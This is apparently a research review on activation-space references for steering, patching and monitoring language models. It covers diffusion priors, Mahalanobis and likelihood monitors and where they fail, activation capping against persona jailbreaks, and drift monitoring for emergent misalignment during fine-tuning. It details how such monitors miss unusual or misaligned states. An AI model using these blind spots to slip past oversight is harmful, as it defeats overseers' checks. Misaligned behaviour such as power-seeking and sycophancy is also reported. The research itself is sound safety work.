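The prior comes closer than the SAE to the real distribution in both Llama 1B and Llama 8B, though the SAE has the easier task because it starts from real activations. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to protein sequence models, divides each distance by its floor so that models of different widths can be compared. By that measure, on which lower scores are closer, the largest priors score 2.4 for Llama 1B and 2.3 for Llama 8B, while the SAEs score 9.0 and 2.7. The prior's advantage is therefore small in Llama 8B, the model Luo and colleagues used for their tests on a chat model.

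The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances. Random draws from a fitted Gaussian would therefore score near the lowest achievable distance, yet Finlayson and colleagues showed that later layers process such draws differently from real activations. So a low score doesn't show that the prior has learned more than a Gaussian would.

The prior's effect on the language model is better evidence. Luo and colleagues use the prior to correct steered activations, which can be so far from normal that the model writes gibberish. They add the steering vector, standardise the result, blend it with noise up to t = 0.5, and use the prior to remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise blurs the details of the steered state, and the prior fills them in with what is usual for the base model. Starting from a higher noise level lets the prior change the state more.

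For a given steering effect, the corrected model wrote more fluently in tests on sentiment, SAE features and personas. The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as an average activation. Larger priors with lower diffusion loss gave better steering. On Llama 1B, the loss fell with the amount of computation C as

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169)

so each 60-fold increase in computation halved the remaining distance to 0.52.

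The prior's internal units also represent recognisable concepts. In 113 yes-or-no classification tasks on Llama 8B, the best single unit of the prior averaged an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the language model's own neurons and 0.76 for SAE latents.

### Using the base prior in the instruct model

Luo and colleagues ran two tests of the base prior on the instruct version of Llama 8B. In the first, they put ordinary, unsteered activations through the blend-and-denoise procedure and measured how much the model's next-token loss rose. They compared the prior with Llama Scope's base-model SAE.

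| Method, trained on base activations | Rise in loss, base model | Rise in loss, instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Generative Latent Prior | 0.0513 | 0.0860 |
| SAE | 0.1976 | 0.2224 |

The prior does less than half as much damage as the SAE in the instruct model, and Luo and colleagues describe the loss of quality in transfer as minor for both. However, the prior's damage is 68% higher in the instruct model than in the base model, compared with 13% higher for the SAE. The reason is unclear without a prior trained on the instruct model, because that prior might also do more damage there than the base prior does in the base model.

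The test used 2,048 sequences of web text, each at most 128 tokens long, and left the special tokens unchanged. It therefore provides little evidence about chat format, where post-training has its clearest effects. As in the SAE transfer tests, the rise in loss could also understate the change if the correction made the instruct model more like a base model.

In the second test, Luo and colleagues steered the instruct model towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For each trait, they took 10 answers to each of 20 questions and had a language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for fluency. With the base prior's correction, the trait was stronger at the same level of fluency.

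The base prior's correction evidently removes something harmful that the steering vector adds, even in a model the prior was not trained on. If the correction only weakened the steering, the researchers could get the same result by steering less, and the trade-off between trait and fluency would not improve.

But the test can't show that the correction preserves the model's assistant behavior. Villains, flatterers and confident falsehoods are common in web text, so a base prior should handle these traits well. The judge did not score whether the model still refused harmful requests or ended its turn properly. The evil-persona answers that Luo and colleagues print had a fluency score of only 34, and little of an assistant's usual manner remains at that score.

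### Could the correction remove legitimate chat content?

The prior pulls a state towards what is usual for the base model, whether the unusual part came from steering or post-training. A Gaussian version of the prior shows how strong the pull could be.

Suppose that, after standardising, base activations vary along some direction with mean 0 and standard deviation s. A perfectly trained prior would then return a state at x to an average position of kx, where

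k = (1 − t)s / √((1 − t)²s² + t²)

At the starting level of 0.5, this simplifies to k = s / √(s² + 1).

| Spread of base activations along the direction (s) | Share of the displacement that survives (k) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 95% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 0.3 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 10% |

The correction changes little along directions where the base model varies widely, but removes nearly all of the displacement where it hardly varies. This is useful when the displacement is an artefact of steering. But a direction that post-training brought into use would also have a small s, and the correction would remove most of the chat model's own signal along it. With a lower starting level of 0.2, 37% of the displacement would remain at s = 0.1, though more of any artefact would remain too.

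The real prior is not Gaussian and may preserve more than a Gaussian would. If the chat state combines concepts from web text in a way the base model sometimes does, the combination could fit the prior and be left unchanged. Feature drift would therefore be less of a problem than entirely new directions.

Luo and colleagues did not test for this kind of erasure. The later work on protein models could not have, because it did not compare a base model with a chat version. A direct test would pass unsteered chat activations from ordinary templated conversations through the base prior, then compare the chat model's predictions with and without the correction. Measuring the strength of chat-specific crosscoder latents before and after the correction would show which content disappeared. A second prior, trained on the chat model's activations in the same format, would show how much of the damage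 comes from fitting the prior to the wrong model.

### Why a high probability can mislead

Luo and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that a high diffusion loss might flag unusual activations, as it has for images. A flow-matching model can also provide an explicit likelihood, the probability density it assigns to a particular state. Image researchers have found that treating low likelihood as a sign of abnormality can fail badly.

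*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) demonstrates the failure with flow-matching models. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, was tested on whether low likelihood identified pictures of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. The AUROC was 0.105, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the model usually assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs. In the reverse test, a model trained on SVHN identified the CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.980.

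Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is the geometry behind the Mahalanobis trap. The density of a Gaussian is highest at the mean, but when the number of dimensions d is large, almost all samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √d from the mean. A point near the mean therefore has a very high likelihood but doesn't resemble a typical sample. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath instead blame errors in the fitted models. Others point out that likelihood depends mostly on low-level detail, so simple images score well whatever they show. In Bomatter and colleagues' tests, images with plain backgrounds had the highest likelihoods.

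Activations could produce the same failure. In the Gaussian example, chat activations with 10% less variance in every direction had an average D² of 3,686 instead of 4,096. The base Gaussian would assign them a higher likelihood than it assigns to the base model's own activations, so a monitor that flags only low likelihood would pass nearly all of them. This is realistic because Li and colleagues found that post-training reduced the effective rank of activations in three Qwen models, although a lower effective rank does not always mean a smaller total variance.

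Diffusion loss can have the same weakness. If the standardised activations form a Gaussian with no correlations, the best prediction of the velocity at t = 0.5 is zero. The expected loss per coordinate is then

1 + ‖x‖² / d

A typical activation has a loss of 2, but one exactly at the mean has a loss of 1 and would look like the most ordinary state. Moving a typical activation's coordinate from 0 to 3 along one of 4,096 directions raises the loss only to about 2.002, so large changes in a single direction are diluted here too. Other noise levels weigh the activation differently, and averaging over several might help.

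Typicality tests address the first problem by flagging unusually low or high likelihoods. Compared with plain likelihood, this raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.105 to 0.790 but lowered it for celebrity faces from 0.496 to 0.421. The faces had likelihoods close to those of the training photographs, so the test could not separate them.

Bomatter and colleagues' method runs the flow backwards, turning each image into the noise that would have generated it. If the image fits the training distribution, that noise should look like independent draws from a bell curve. Their test checks the shape of the noise values' distribution and looks for patterns between neighbouring values. It reached 0.946 for house numbers and 0.671 for faces. The shape check could apply directly to activations, but the pattern check needs the values to be in a meaningful order, and an activation's coordinates have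 no natural order.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio compares the probability of a state under two references. In the one-dimensional example, with means of 0 for base and 3 for chat and standard deviations of 1, the logarithm of the ratio is

log [p_chat(x) / p_base(x)] = x²/2 − (x − 3)²/2 = 3x − 4.5

A positive value favours the chat model and a negative one the base model.

| State | Log ratio | Distance from the base mean | Distance from the chat mean |
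|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −22.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0 | −4.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | 22.5 | 9 | 6 |

The state at 9 is about six billion times as probable under the chat reference as under the base reference, a log ratio of about 22.5, yet it lies 6 standard deviations from the chat mean. A state at the chat mean has a log ratio of only 4.5. The ratio shows which reference fits better, but both may fit poorly, and in this example the most extreme ratios occur for states that are highly unusual under both references.

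In return, the ratio avoids dilution. Suppose the two references differ by 3 along one of 4,096 directions and are identical along the rest. The identical directions cancel, and the log ratio is still 3x − 4.5, where x is the position along the direction that differs. The ratio separates base from chat activations with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with only about 0.53 for Mahalanobis distance from the base mean, which sums over all 4,096 directions.

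The two scores are therefore more useful together, because the ratio can show whether a state is closer to the base or chat model, and a calibrated distance from the better reference can test whether the state fits that reference at all. The ratio also requires a second density model, and Bomatter and colleagues note that image researchers often have no obvious second dataset to fit one to. For a chat model, the base model's activations are a natural choice when its weights are available, although researchers would still have to train a density model for each.

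When the two references have unequal spreads, the ratio can favour the one whose mean is farther away. The example's template tokens have mean 6 and standard deviation 0.5. A state at 12 is closer to that mean than to the general chat mean of 3, but it is 12 standard deviations from the template mean and only 9 from the general chat mean, so the ratio strongly favours the general chat reference. Far enough from both means, the Gaussian with the wider spread always assigns the higher density.

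### Pretrained and fine-tuned representations as detectors

Researchers have also asked whether fine-tuning makes a model better at revealing unusual inputs. They fit a density to the model's internal representations of ordinary inputs, then test whether inputs from elsewhere score as unusual. Fort and colleagues argued in 2021 that large image models need fine-tuning on labelled examples to detect outside inputs that closely resemble the ordinary ones. Their detector also needed labels, because it fitted a separate mean for each class. By 2024, Zhang and colleagues had found that simple scores, such as the distance to the nearest known example, could work well on the representations of newer pretrained image models.

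Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested this more widely, on 59 combinations of model and task in vision and language. They left the models unchanged and used no labels. One detector was the Mahalanobis distance from a single overall mean, with a small constant added to the covariance. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the representations and calculates a typicality score:

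T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

Here s is the gradient of the log density, which points towards more probable states, and κ measures how sharply the density curves. For a standard Gaussian, T equals ‖z‖²/d, so it is close to 1 on the shell where typical states lie and 0 at the mean. ReSCOPED records the usual values of T on ordinary inputs and flags rare values, whether high or low. Luo and colleagues proposed a similar use for their prior, but ReSCOPED adds a safeguard against states that look too probable.

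Using the frozen image model DINOv3-L, ReSCOPED separated two similar image collections, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.943, close to that of fine-tuned models. For text, Barkley and colleagues used BERT, an older model, and Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters. On BERT, the better detector depended on the dataset. On larger Qwen3 models, both detectors improved and the difference between them became negligible. ReSCOPED added about 5.4 milliseconds per input on the 4-billion-parameter model, so a product could use it to screen requests before the model answers.

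These results show that detecting unusual inputs often doesn't require fine-tuning. But Barkley and colleagues fitted each detector to representations from the same model it monitored, so the results don't show that a base model's density can be used to judge a chat model's activations. In this debate, fine-tuning means training on a labelled task, which may change representations quite differently from chat training.

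Unusual inputs are also easier to detect than unusual states in one respect. An operator could run a base model alongside the chat model and score the base model's own activations with a density model fitted to base-model activations, which would avoid any mismatch in weights. This could flag a strange request, but it would miss a steering vector added inside the chat model until the steered answer became unusual text.

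## Which reference fits which experiment?

An edited activation can lie far from every ordinary activation without harming an experiment. Grant and colleagues describe when it does cause harm.

The support of the natural distribution is the set of activations that can occur on the data, and each class of input has its own smaller support. Under this definition, an edit meant to move the model into class A is divergent if the resulting activation lies outside the support for A.

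It is easy to make a divergent edit by accident. Suppose natural states fill a disc of radius 1, and an experimenter combines the horizontal coordinate of a state at (1, 0) with the vertical coordinate of a state at (0, 1). The patched state, (1, 1), is 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, given enough patches, this happens for almost every shape other than a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

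### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A divergence is harmless to many claims if the rest of the network ignores it. If ψ is the computation that follows and X a set of states, the behavioural null-space contains every change that ψ ignores on all of them:

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

In a related case, the later layers use only the sign of a coordinate. Moving it from 2 to 9 leaves the output unchanged, even if natural values never exceed 3. The unnatural value is fine for a claim about the output, but it could mislead someone studying a layer in between, which may respond to the 9 before a later layer discards the difference.

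Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on every natural state in that context. They build a small network with four inputs and three hidden units, which output zero instead of a negative number. The network's score is the sum of the three units' outputs, and a positive score means class A. They then add the average A state minus the average B state, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state.

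| State | Inputs | Hidden units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Edited B, case 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B, case 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both B states count as A after the edit, but case 1 does so only because of the third unit, which is inactive on every natural state. The result therefore doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

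As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the edited state onto the nearest weighted average of natural A states. The switch to A then disappears, and they take this as confirmation that divergence caused the switch. But in this network the projection lands on (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two natural A states, and the network gives that point a score of 0 as well. An average of natural states can itself be unnatural, so a failed edit after projection is weak evidence about the original edit.

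An edit can also cause a dormant behavioural change, which appears only in contexts the experimenter did not test. In an extended version of the network, a context value v can push the answer towards a third class, C. The edited state from case 1 gives A when v is below 0.75 and C when it is above, whereas no natural state gives C while v is below 1. Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the null-space and trying the edit in varied contexts.

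Reducing divergence seems to help edits transfer. One way to reduce it is to add a training penalty that pulls each edited state towards the average of natural states with the intended properties. On a Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the edits less successful. On artificial data, edits learned with the penalty alone transferred better to held-out classes, and divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in how well edits transferred.

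The choice of reference matters because the support is defined for one model and one body of data. A pathway might be inactive on every web page but active in every chat. An edit that used it would then be pernicious by one reference and ordinary by the other. This is an inference, since Grant and colleagues did not compare base and chat models.

### Why reachability cannot rank edits

To prove that almost no steered state is reachable, Mishra and colleagues assume that the network's activation functions are smooth enough to match their Taylor series around every point, as GELU and tanh are. They also assume that the initial weights come from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, that training takes a finite number of steps, and that the arithmetic is exact.

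For a prompt s and a steering vector v, they measure the squared distance between the steered state and the natural state of another prompt s′:

g = ‖F(s′) − (F(s) + v)‖²

This is a smooth function of the weights and the vector, and it is not zero everywhere, so the probability that it equals zero is zero. There are countably many prompts, so the probability of matching any of them is also zero.

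The result holds for random vectors and for the usual difference between two average activations, provided each average covers at least two prompts. An experimenter could also choose a vector that reproduces another prompt's state exactly, which is equivalent to patching in a whole activation from that prompt's run. The patched state is reachable, but the states at the next token will almost surely differ between the two runs.

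Since even a tiny nudge makes a state unreachable, the theorem cannot help an experimenter choose a steering strength. It also does not cover rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, so adding 0.001 to a coordinate of 1 leaves it at 1. A small enough edit therefore leaves the state unchanged and still reachable. Mishra and colleagues leave rounding and near-matches to future work, although they got similar results in experiments with a model stored in 4 bits.

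Those experiments also suggest a more useful measure, the distance from a steered activation to the nearest natural one. At each position, the researchers searched the whole vocabulary for the token whose natural activation was closest to the steered one. No token matched, but the closest was usually the one already in the prompt, even under strong steering. The distance varies between edits, so it can be used to rank them once someone has chosen which natural states to count.

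### Steering or patching a chat model

For edits to a chat model, the best reference is the same model's activations in its usual format at the same token position. Post-training fitted the later layers to the states that the earlier layers produce there, so those are the states they normally process.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. They asked the chat version of Gemma 3 27B how confident it was in its answers to trivia questions, and traced its reply to information stored at the newline just after the answer. Their steering vector was the average activation on 25 high-confidence trials minus the average on 25 low-confidence ones. They scaled it to 3% of the activation's length and multiplied it by 2 or 5. The reported confidence rose when they added the vector at the newline and fell when they subtracted it.

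To check whether these edits pushed activations outside the natural range, they compared each steered activation with its original. They then compared the results with those for pairs of natural activations at the same position, drawn from 3,000 trials. The table gives their figures for layer 25, with natural ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Position and scale | Cosine with original | Natural range of cosine | Length relative to original | Natural range of length ratio |
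|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newline, scale 2 | 0.999 | 0.998–1.000 | 0.96–1.04 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Newline, scale 5 | 0.992–0.994 | 0.998–1.000 | 0.91–1.10 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Next token, scale 2 | 0.998–0.999 | 0.997–1.000 | 0.96–1.04 | 0.90–1.11 |
| Next token, scale 5 | 0.993–0.995 | 0.997–1.000 | 0.91–1.10 | 0.90–1.11 |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that their edits stayed within natural variation. That is right for length, and at scale 2 it is also right for cosine. At scale 5 the cosines fall below the natural range. A cosine of 0.992 is an angle of 7.3 degrees, about twice the 3.6 degrees for 0.998.

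A good control supports the main finding. The same kind of edit at the next token moved the activation about as far but had no effect on confidence, so leaving the usual range does not by itself explain the result. In another test, the researchers replaced the activation at the newline with a real one from a different trial. Confidence shifted towards the donor trial's level, and the shift was larger than when donor and recipient had similar confidence to begin with.

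A stricter check would use the Mahalanobis distance, given enough trials to fit it at the same position. Unlike cosine and length, this distance shows whether an edit moved the state in a direction in which natural states hardly vary.

The best objection to such a close match is that experimenters often steer a model because they want a state it rarely enters, so an unusual score may mean only that the edit worked. A fairer comparison would use the rare occasions when the model shows the target behaviour unprompted, as the swaps between trials did for confidence.

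Running the chat model on plain documents gives a wider reference, with the right weights and almost unlimited text. But these documents lack the chat template's positions, where much of the behavioural difference between base and chat models lies. The base model offers the broadest coverage, and the Generative Latent Prior improved steering in a chat model even though it was trained only on base activations. However, when Minder and colleagues passed unmodified base-model states into a chat model's later layers, its predictions differed greatly from its normal ones, so a state typical of the base model can still be a poor one to patch into a chat model.

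### Finding what fine-tuning added

The preference reverses when the question is what training changed. The reference should then come from the model before that training, because whatever the training added would count as normal under a reference taken afterward.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measure change this way in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Emergent misalignment is the spread of misbehaviour from narrow training to unrelated questions, as in the GPT-4o experiments. They track seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they write five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and pair them with 30 questions. They apply the chat template and average the activations at the last prompt token for each set of prompts. The trait's direction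 d is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1.

They fix the directions before training starts. At each checkpoint k they run 115 neutral prompts, average the activations at the last token to get h̄ₖ, and calculate the drift along each trait:

Δs = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · d

Seven drift values are measured from the starting model, h̄₀, and a regression uses them to predict the rate of misaligned answers. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it on four training datasets and tested it on three others, using four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It missed 4 of 217 checkpoints at which more than 6% of answers were misaligned, and raised 5 false alarms on the other 251.

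Distance from an earlier reference does not show whether a change is bad. The researchers trained models on the same questions about extreme sports, with either dangerous or harmless answers. Harmless training moved Llama 72% as far as dangerous training did, and Qwen 65% as far. Yet misaligned answers stayed below 0.5% after harmless training and reached between 7.4% and 26.4% after dangerous training. The regression could usually distinguish the two because it had been trained on labelled examples to identify dangerous combinations of drift.

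A monitor calibrated on runs that started from a clean model failed to detect models that were already misaligned when training began. One likely reason is that drift is measured from the starting model, so a fault already present there doesn't add to it. Using chat-model activations as the reference would hide the effects of chat training in the same way.

Nghiem and colleagues use "base model" to mean an instruction-tuned model before further training. Their study therefore supports using the model from before the change as the reference, and extending this to the pretrained model is an inference. In practice, a pretrained model may not follow the system prompts that define the traits, so the directions might have to come from the chat model even if the zero point came from the pretrained model.

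Only an experiment in the chat model, in the format people use, can show whether a difference between the two models affects behaviour. Using that format from the start also covers the template positions, provided the pretrained model can handle the template.

### Keeping an assistant in its usual character

Activation capping is the clearest use of a chat model as its own standard. At each token, Lu and colleagues update the activation h by

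h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it and τ is the floor. If v has length 1, the position is 2 and the floor is 5, the update adds 3v. If the position is 7, the activation stays the same.

Capping activations in a single layer was not enough. The best settings capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four capability tests.

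The floor is only loosely typical. Lu and colleagues calculated it from 912,000 answers in which the models either acted normally or played roles, so the data contain far more role-play than ordinary use does. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and kept the 25th because it best balanced safety and ability. They add that the average default answer lies at about the same point. If default answers scatter evenly around their average, the floor raises about half of them, so capping changes ordinary answers as well as strange ones.

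A model's usual state also depends on the kind of conversation. With simulated users, all three models stayed near their default while helping with code and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position on the axis. Using a single floor could therefore mean treating a state that is ordinary in one kind of conversation as a departure from character.

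A departure is not always harmful, either. A model's position after adopting a role correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it then answered harmful questions. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. Harmful behaviour also need not be a departure, since a bad habit that the model shows in every conversation would fall inside any range calibrated on its own behaviour.

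There is some reason to use the base model as the standard here, because the assistant character seems to draw on it. Lu and colleagues took the axis from chat models and used it to steer base versions of Gemma and Llama while the models completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end led to more completions about being a therapist or consultant and fewer about having a religious purpose. But these are human characters, and a base model has no default character to return to. A chat model reading documents is little better as a standard, because without an assistant turn there is no assistant behaviour to measure.

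### One refusal under several references

Suppose a user makes a harmful request and the chat model is about to refuse. The state to judge is its activation at the last template token before the answer, measured along a refusal direction. No study has scored such a state against all the candidate references, so the numbers here are invented and the conclusions are inferences.

Suppose the state is at 7. At this token, chat states have a mean of 1 for harmless requests and 7 for refused requests, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. One request in 50 is refused.

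| Reference | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance of the state at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, same conversations and token | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Chat model, all tokens | 0.5 | 2 | 3.25 |
| Chat model, last template token, ordinary mix of requests | 1.12 | 1.31 | 4.5 |
| Chat model, last template token, harmless requests only | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Chat model, last template token, refused requests only | 7 | 1 | 0 |

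The state is very unusual compared with base-model activations. This is useful for studying what post-training added, because the chat model has a strong signal here that the base model lacks. But it would be a mistake for a monitor to raise an alarm over it, since the model is doing what its developers intended.

The state looks mildly unusual against the chat reference over all tokens, but mostly because that reference mixes token positions that serve different functions. Its wide spread would also make real anomalies look less unusual. If a harmless request wrongly produced a state at 6, that state would be only 2.75 standard deviations from the mean of this reference, compared with 5 from the mean for harmless requests at the right token.

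The reference with the right weights, format and position still gives a distance of 4.5 standard deviations on the ordinary mix. One in 100 states lies that far above the mean, because half of all refusals lie at 7 or above. If the states formed a single bell curve, only about three in a million would. The mean and standard deviation describe two separate groups badly. A density model that allowed for both groups, or a percentile, would rate a refusal as uncommon but normal.

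Only the comparison with refused requests would show a problem if a harmful request left the state at 1. That value is entirely typical of the ordinary mix, but it is 6 standard deviations below the usual state for such requests. A monitor can find this failure only if it has separate information that the request is harmful. Refused requests are also the better reference for patching a refusal into another run, because the later layers normally receive such a state when a request is refused.

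### Setting the threshold

Whatever the reference, the threshold should be set on ordinary data that wasn't used to fit the reference. Suppose a researcher fits a Gaussian to 300 activations reduced to 100 dimensions. Those activations have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of just under 100. If the data are Gaussian, new activations from the same source average about 152, because the covariance was fitted partly to random variation in the original sample. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the original distances would flag about nine in ten of the new activations.

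The remedy is to split the ordinary conversations into three parts, all in the deployment format, with activations measured at the same layer and position. The first part is used to fit the reference, the second to set the threshold and the third to check the false-alarm rate. Each conversation should go entirely into one part, since tokens from the same conversation resemble one another.

The size of the second part limits how low the false-alarm rate can be. If 999 held-out states and the next ordinary state all come from the same distribution, the next one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring higher than all the others, so setting the threshold at the highest held-out score gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With fewer held-out states, a rate this low requires assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

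An overall rate can hide a group of requests that the monitor flags far too often. In the invented example, a threshold at the 99th percentile of ordinary requests would fall at 7. It would flag 1% of all requests, including half of the refusals and almost nothing else. Leaving harmful requests out of the calibration data would be worse, because the 99.9th percentile would then be about 4.1 and nearly every refusal would set off the alarm. Refusals need their own held-out set. Since they make up one request in 50, collecting 99 of them takes about 5,000 conversations. Yoo and colleagues' results with the English floor suggest that each language needs its own set too.

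Thresholds also need checking after further training. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated a monitor on LoRA runs, then applied it to models with all their weights retrained. It still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93, but at the old threshold it missed about 22% of the dangerous ones, up from 1.8%.
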